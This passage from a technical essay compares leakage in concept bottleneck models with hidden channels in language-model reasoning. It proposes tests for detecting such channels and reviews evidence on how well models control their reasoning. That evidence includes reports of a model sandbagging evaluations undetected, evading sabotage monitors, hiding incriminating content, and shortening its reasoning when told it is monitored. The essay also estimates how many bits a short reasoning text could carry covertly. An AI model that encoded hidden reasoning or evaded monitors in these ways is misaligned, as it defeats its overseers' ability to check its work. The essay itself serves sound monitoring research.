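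A separate side channel would leave the spread information untouched, but the doctor still couldn't check what the channel carried. It might also contain a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in training but fails elsewhere. A bird classifier could learn to recognise waterbirds partly from the water behind them while its concept scores for beaks and wings stayed accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts and changes in the data are legitimate concerns, but sets shortcuts aside because all neural networks can learn them. That is true, but people choose concept bottlenecks partly to make shortcuts visible, and those in a side channel would be hidden.

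*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, shows the limits of the two conditions. It proves that correcting a concept can increase the loss even when localisation holds exactly and the other condition holds as closely as one likes. The conditions describe where information is, but not how the label predictor responds when a user changes only one part.

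Correcting a concept can make the predicted label wrong. Suppose a side channel records only whether the predicted wing colour, "black" or "not black", matches the usual colour for the bird's species. The label predictor combines this record with the predicted colour and always gets the species right, even when the encoder gets the wings wrong. If a birdwatcher then corrects the wing colour, the side channel still describes the old prediction, so the label predictor gets the species wrong.

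Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting concepts can increase loss by an arbitrarily large amount, but their proof applies to squared error on numerical labels. In a classifier with hard concepts, corrections can change only the answers where the encoder made a mistake, which limits how much accuracy can fall.

Their experiments on CUB used 80 sets of 50 concepts. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and compared the loss at each step with the loss before any correction.

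| Training | Change in loss after all corrections | Largest increase along the way | Orders with a harmful step | Accuracy on species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention loss | +0.0198 | — | — | 77.9% |
| With L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| With L_int and L_mono | — | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

L_int made full correction safe on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was higher at some point than at the start. A user who corrects only a few concepts could therefore end up with a worse prediction. The increases were small, however, and an order counts toward the 91.2% if the loss is even slightly above its starting value at any of the 50 steps.

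The added loss, L_mono, penalises every correction that makes the prediction worse. If the prediction loss goes from 0.70 to 0.72, then 0.65, then 0.66 over three corrections, the penalties are 0.02, 0 and 0.01. L_mono reduced the largest increase in prediction loss by more than 90% while barely lowering accuracy. The concept predictions became slightly less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.141 without either loss, 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both. Corrections also made predictions worse more often where the concepts explained less of the label, which is where the case for leakage is strongest.

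### What a response to corrections leaves open

Even if every correction helped, that would not show that the concepts alone determine the answer. Suppose a model starts with a score of 1 for black wings or −1 for other wings, then adds a value from its side channel. It names species A if the total is positive. In 70% of photographs, the side-channel value is above 1 or below −1, so it decides the answer by itself. Wing colour decides the other 30%. If the encoder gets the wings wrong in a fifth of those, correcting them could raise accuracy by six percentage points, even though wing colour makes no difference to most of the model's answers.

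Parisini and colleagues therefore treat corrections as a one-sided test. A model has leaked if its accuracy falls when it receives the true concepts, but a rise in accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. They found concept embedding models that leaked severely yet performed as well as possible after full correction. Leakage may even be why some of them respond well to correction. Their training includes corrected concepts, so these models can learn to store more information about the label in the vector that matches a concept's true value. Correcting the concept then switches the label predictor to that vector. Parisini and colleagues found this pattern on two of five datasets, including CUB.

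Perhaps the clearest example comes from Espinosa Zarlenga's own experiments, in which one network had no bottleneck and was trained on concept labels only through L_int, which set 22 chosen units to the true concept values. Its accuracy rose when experimenters later corrected those units, although the rest of the network could still pass any information to the label prediction.

Corrections test necessity, meaning whether changing a concept changes the answer. Testing whether anything else drives the answer requires holding the concepts fixed and changing or removing everything else, as Debot and Marra's bottleneck mode does for side channels. Detecting information hidden in the concept scores requires a further test, such as replacing 0.8 and 0.9 with 1 and checking whether the predicted species changes.

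## Checking enforced reasoning for hidden channels

Developers can check a language model's enforced reasoning for leakage much as researchers check a concept bottleneck model. But there are more places to check, because the reasoning consists of both the words and the cached states the model computed as it wrote them.

### Where information can still pass

With an attention mask, the main hidden channel is the cached states of the reasoning tokens. Wang and colleagues block the answer tokens from attending to the question, but the reasoning tokens still attend to it, so their states can carry information that the text doesn't. On a multiplication problem, the model could write "Multiply by the tens, multiply by the units, then add the two results" while the states at those tokens encode the product, 1,702. A text bottleneck closes this channel by computing new states from the reasoning text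 alone.

A text bottleneck still passes on every word, and word choice can carry information. Two traces can mean the same thing to a person but differ in phrasing, order or length. If those differences depend on the answer, a model that has learned the pattern can recover the answer from them. A solver such as Python closes this channel because it returns the same result regardless of the comments in the code.

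A model can also reach an answer early and then write steps that lead to it. The text then contains the answer but not what produced it. Even running the text through a solver can't prevent this, since the model can write `answer = 1702` and the solver will return that value.

Some methods leave part of the input unmasked. Wang and colleagues keep the answer options visible, along with a fifth of the question's tokens on true-or-false tasks. Methods that only steer the model or change its training leave the whole question visible.

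Finally, the model can use facts and skills in its weights that the text doesn't spell out. If the reasoning contains only "The question is 47 × 36" and the model can multiply those numbers internally, it can answer 1,692 without any written steps, even behind a text bottleneck, because the text itself passes the question through.

| Method | Cached states | Wording | Early answer | Unmasked material | Knowledge in the weights |
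|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, contrastive decoding, training updates and rewards | Open | Open | Open | The whole question | Open |
| Attention mask | Open | Open | Open | Answer options and part of some questions | Open |
| Text bottleneck | Closed | Open | Open | Closed | Open |
| Solver | Closed | Closed | Open | Closed | Open while the model writes the code |

The entries for the text bottleneck are for a model that receives only its reasoning. Adding the answer options to the prompt would reopen the fourth channel.

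### What carries over from concept bottlenecks

Cached states resemble soft concept scores, which can carry information beyond the concepts they are labeled with. Text resembles hard concepts, because at each step the software turns a set of probabilities into one token, much as rounding turns 0.8 into 1. So deleting the question and recomputing the states is like rounding the scores. Visible answer options act as a side channel. Training one model to both write and read the reasoning resembles joint training.

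If the comparison holds, recomputing the states should lower accuracy wherever they held useful information missing from the text. Rounding lowered the accuracy of [bird classifiers](#how-concept-bottlenecks-leak-and-what-sealing-them-costs) by nine percentage points, but when Wang and colleagues deleted the question instead of masking it, accuracy fell by only about one point, which could be chance. The states may have added little, or the visible options may have made up for their loss. The comparison also implies that sealing a bottleneck lowers accuracy most when the concepts are incomplete. The text bottleneck did lower accuracy most on MMLU, where some questions may be hard to condense into 150 tokens.

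Text has a clear advantage over a fixed list of concepts because a language model can write down any fact it needs. A bird classifier, for example, can't add "has scales" to its list. Espinosa Zarlenga's case for allowing leakage when concepts are missing is therefore weaker for text, unless a length cap forces the model to leave out something it needs.

The disadvantage is that text has no correct labels. Concept researchers define leakage by comparing a model's scores with the true concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga notes that even then they can only estimate it or use proxies. Nobody can supply the one true reasoning for a question, because many different texts would be valid. Two quantities could take the place of the usual definition:

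```
States beyond the text:      I(A; H | C)
Wording beyond the meaning:  I(A; C | M)
```

Here A is the answer, C the text of the reasoning, H the cached states at its tokens and M the meaning of the text. The first quantity needs no annotator, because the text is known exactly. If the mask covers the whole question P, the first quantity equals I(P;A|C), which is zero when reasoning is complete. They are equal because the question and the text together determine the states, and the question can affect the answer only through those states. The second quantity depends on someone's judgment of which texts mean the same thing.

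Even the first quantity, I(P;A|C), is hard to measure from ordinary transcripts, because the text nearly determines the question. For example, a text that contains "47 × 30" and "47 × 6" almost always comes from the question 47 × 36. I(P;A|C) is therefore close to zero even if the model took its answer entirely from the cached states. It becomes informative only when an experimenter pairs the same text with different questions.

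Later steps in reasoning also build on earlier ones, whereas a user can correct one concept score and leave the others alone. Changing 282 to 382 leaves an outdated 1,692 in the next sentence, so the experimenter has to remove it, correct it or let the model rewrite the rest. Concept researchers also count extra information shared between concepts as leakage, but steps in an argument are supposed to share information.

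### How much a short text can hold

A length cap can't rule out a hidden answer. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry up to log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. Choosing among four options takes only log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and a four-digit answer such as 1,692 takes about 13, because there are 9,000 four-digit numbers. The 50-token cap that Viteri and colleagues set for ARC-Challenge still leaves room for about 850 bits.

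These are upper limits, since most token sequences are gibberish. A model's choice of tokens can also be very narrow at the start of its reasoning. In *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026), Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a probability of 99.89% as its first word and OLMo-3.1-32B gave it 99.52%, with "Alright" taking almost all of the rest. If we treat this as a choice between two words, the first token carries about 0.01 bits in Qwen and 0.04 bits in OLMo.

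To keep 100 tokens below 2 bits, however, the average would have to stay under 0.02 bits per token. The whole text would have to be about as predictable as that opening "Okay", but Van Deventer and colleagues found that the range of likely tokens widens after the first two. Any text varied enough to explain a solution therefore has enough capacity to hide a letter.

In Viteri and colleagues' Wikipedia task, the 50-token cap on reasoning prevents the model from copying out the 100 tokens it has to predict, but not from encoding a compressed version. At the bottlenecked model's average log-probability of −2.56, the continuation takes about 3.7 bits per token to encode, or 370 bits in total, and the reasoning has room for more than twice that. A better safeguard is that the model hasn't seen the continuation when it writes its reasoning.

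Viteri and colleagues argue that, in question answering, the model can't work out the answer while reading the question, so it has no answer to store. This argument is convincing for sums of 15 numbers but much less so for ARC-Challenge, whose questions models can often answer without writing any reasoning.

Whether training is likely to produce a hidden code depends partly on the KL penalty. Suppose the frozen model's possible texts all have the same meaning and fall into four equally likely groups, and the trained model always picks from the group that matches the answer. This adds ln 4, or 1.39 nats, to the KL divergence. At the weight of 0.1 that Viteri and colleagues use, the penalty is 0.14. If the code raises the answer's probability from 25% to nearly 100%, the reward rises by 1.39. The penalty cancels only a tenth of this gain, although the exact ratio would differ because training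 rescales the rewards.

A better reason to doubt that a code will develop is that the model can more easily state the answer openly. It already understands "The answer is C", whereas a private pattern earns no reward until the model has learned both to write it and to read it. Training should therefore produce the open statement first, unless something discourages it. A developer who combined a text bottleneck with a penalty for stating the answer would remove the easier option and create the kind of conflict between rewards that [led a model to conceal its cheating](#rewarding-or-penalising-what-the-reasoning-says).

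### Five checks

Neither the design nor the length cap rules out hidden channels, so a developer has to test the finished model. Each check in the table changes one thing, and its result depends on where the answer comes from.

| Check | If the written steps supply the answer | If a hidden channel supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the states from the text alone | The answer stays the same | Cached states: accuracy falls |
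| Paraphrase the text | The answer stays the same | Wording: accuracy falls |
| Change the reader | Any model that can follow the steps gets the answer | Wording: only the original model does. Knowledge in the weights: only models that could solve the problem themselves do |
| Swap the question and keep the text | The answer stays the same | Cached states or unmasked material: the answer moves towards the new question |
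| Edit one step | The answer follows the edit | Knowledge in the weights or an early answer: the answer often stays the same |

#### Recomputing the states

Deleting the question is the simplest way to run the first check, but it also changes the prompt, as Wang and colleagues note about their own comparison of masking and deletion. A cleaner version would leave the question in place and recompute the reasoning tokens' states with their attention to the question blocked. This would keep every token in its position and remove only the question's influence on those states. If accuracy fell, the states had been supplying information that the words did not.

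#### Paraphrasing

In the second check, a model that hasn't seen the question paraphrases the reasoning, keeping every number and claim. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing barely affected accuracy, but their model had not been trained to answer from its reasoning alone. Neither Viteri and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran this check. The random damage in the text bottleneck experiments can't replace it, because deleting tokens destroys the meaning as well as the wording.

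Paraphrasing can preserve a signal in the order of the steps or in which facts the model includes. It can also lower accuracy when there is no hidden signal, for example by miscopying a number. Running the same paraphrases through a model trained without a bottleneck would show how much accuracy loss to expect from paraphrasing itself.

#### Changing the reader

[Three other models could use the text bottleneck's reasoning](#making-the-model-answer-from-its-visible-reasoning-alone) on school mathematics, which is evidence against a private code there. A stronger check would remove any statement of the final answer and give the remaining text to two new readers, one able to solve the original problem unaided and the other able to follow written steps but not find them. If both reach the answer, the steps are in the text. If only the stronger reader does, the text may merely identify the problem,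 as "The question is 47 × 36" does. If neither does but the original model still does, a private code becomes the most likely explanation.

#### Swapping the question

With a text bottleneck, swapping the question after the model has written its reasoning should have no effect on the answer beyond random sampling variation, and a larger effect points to a software fault. With a mask, the reasoning tokens can still read the new question, so the swap tests what information their cached states carry. On the two ARC sets, the swap changed only 0.2% to 4.4% of the masked models' answers.

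The result was very different on StrategyQA's true-or-false questions, where [swapping a fully masked question still changed 65% of Llama's answers](#blocking-the-answers-direct-access-to-the-question). Wang and colleagues attribute this to confusion about whether to answer "true" or "false", but confusion alone can't explain so many changes. If the answer came only from the text, both runs would draw from the same distribution. The fully masked model was right 71.4% of the time, so with two possible answers, the two runs would differ in at most 2 × 0.714 × 0.286, or 41%, of cases. The limit rises only to 49% if we assume that every wrong answer was unreadable and that the software counted each of these as a change.

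The new question probably did reach the answer, and since the question was masked, the cached states are the obvious route. Wang and colleagues chose new questions with different answers, so a model that picked them up would tend to switch. A fault in the mask is also possible, and the figure comes from one model on one question set. Still, the result suggests that cached states matter most when the visible reasoning leaves something open, such as which statement the model is judging.

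If part of the question is unmasked, a swap can't show whether that part or the cached states caused the answer to change. Repeating the swap with the visible part held fixed would distinguish between the two causes.

#### Editing one step

A model may correct a planted mistake, so the check is cleaner if the text contains nothing it can recompute. For example, the text could read "The tens give 1,410 and the units give 382", with the final sum removed. A model that uses these steps will answer 1,792. If it answers 1,692, it got that number from something other than the written steps.

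A model can pass all five checks even if it found its answer before writing any reasoning. Suppose it works out 1,692 while reading the question and then writes a correct calculation. A text bottleneck forces it to answer from the written steps, so its answer follows every edit to them. The steps are necessary for the answer it gives, even though it first found that answer without them.

Wang's standard for showing that the visible text causes the answer covers this case. It requires that signs of commitment to an answer appear in the model's hidden states after the written steps, not before them. Probes can test this, although [a model that favours one answer early](#steering-the-model-while-it-reasons-and-answers) can still give a different one.

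### Whether current models use these channels

Most of the evidence concerns the wording of the reasoning, and it comes from ordinary models rather than ones trained under a mask or a bottleneck. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. The models largely failed to do so, though they readily followed such instructions in their final outputs. A model with little control over its reasoning should have difficulty hiding something there on purpose, and Van Deventer and colleagues describe the result as reassuring. However, control increased with model size.

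Van Deventer and colleagues' own experiments make the finding less reassuring. Their eight tasks included leaving out a word, numbering each sentence and writing in capitals. OLMo-3.1-32B complied about 3% of the time, Qwen3-32B 8% and GLM-5.2 50%. Over 63% of the poor responses broke the instruction with their first token. The models often seem to fail because they can't change their usual opening, which a model concealing something wouldn't need to do. Such tests may therefore understate how much control models have over the rest of their reasoning.

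Leaving something out is closer to concealment than writing in capitals is, and it may be a separate ability. Across 12 models, scores on the six tasks that require adding or restyling text correlated with each other at 0.61 on average. Scores on the two tasks that require leaving something out correlated at 0.74, but correlations between the two groups averaged −0.29.

The two groups of tasks also differed in how they related to monitoring. On physics questions, a monitor tried to identify from a model's reasoning which theorems the model had used. It did worse on models good at leaving things out (correlations of −0.55 and −0.37) and better on models good at adding or restyling text (0.29 to 0.74). An average over all eight tasks would hide this difference. With only 12 models, and scores bunched near the top of the scale, these correlations are at most suggestive.

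A little fine-tuning may also be enough to give models more control over their reasoning. In a note for the evaluation organisation METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 240 examples raised average compliance in four open models from 2.9% to 8.8%, on tasks that mostly differed from those in training. With so few examples, the training probably brought out an ability the models already had. Compliance fell as models reasoned for longer, both before fine-tuning and, for the most part, after it, so long reasoning may be harder to control. Nishimura-Gasparian did not test whether the extra control made the models harder to monitor.

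Developers' own models have changed without any such experiment. Nishimura-Gasparian gives compliance rates of 2.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. The news site Forkast reports 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. The versions of the test may differ, but the last jump is so large that the early-2026 description of models as having little control no longer fits frontier models.

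OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These tests don't measure how often Astra conceals anything unprompted. OpenAI found it less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

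OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides encoded reasoning in ordinary text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that long computations have to pass through the text. But Forkast also reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which leaves less legible traces. If the recurrence lets the model compute more before it writes each token, fewer tasks will require it to reason in words, and it could settle on answers to harder problems before writing anything.

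Some channels also don't depend on control over wording. A model can carry an answer in its cached states or recall one from its weights without changing a word, so its control score is no evidence of whether these channels are open or in use. For cached states under a mask, the swap tests by Wang and colleagues are more direct evidence, though they support different conclusions for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

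A simpler way for a model to disclose less is to write less. In a passage of Astra's system card quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI found that telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Shorter text doesn't fully explain the decline in monitorability, because Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to the card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. With a text bottleneck, shortening the reasoning would hurt performance on a long calculation, because the model would have less to answer from, but on a four-option question it could cut its reasoning to a single letter and answer just as well.
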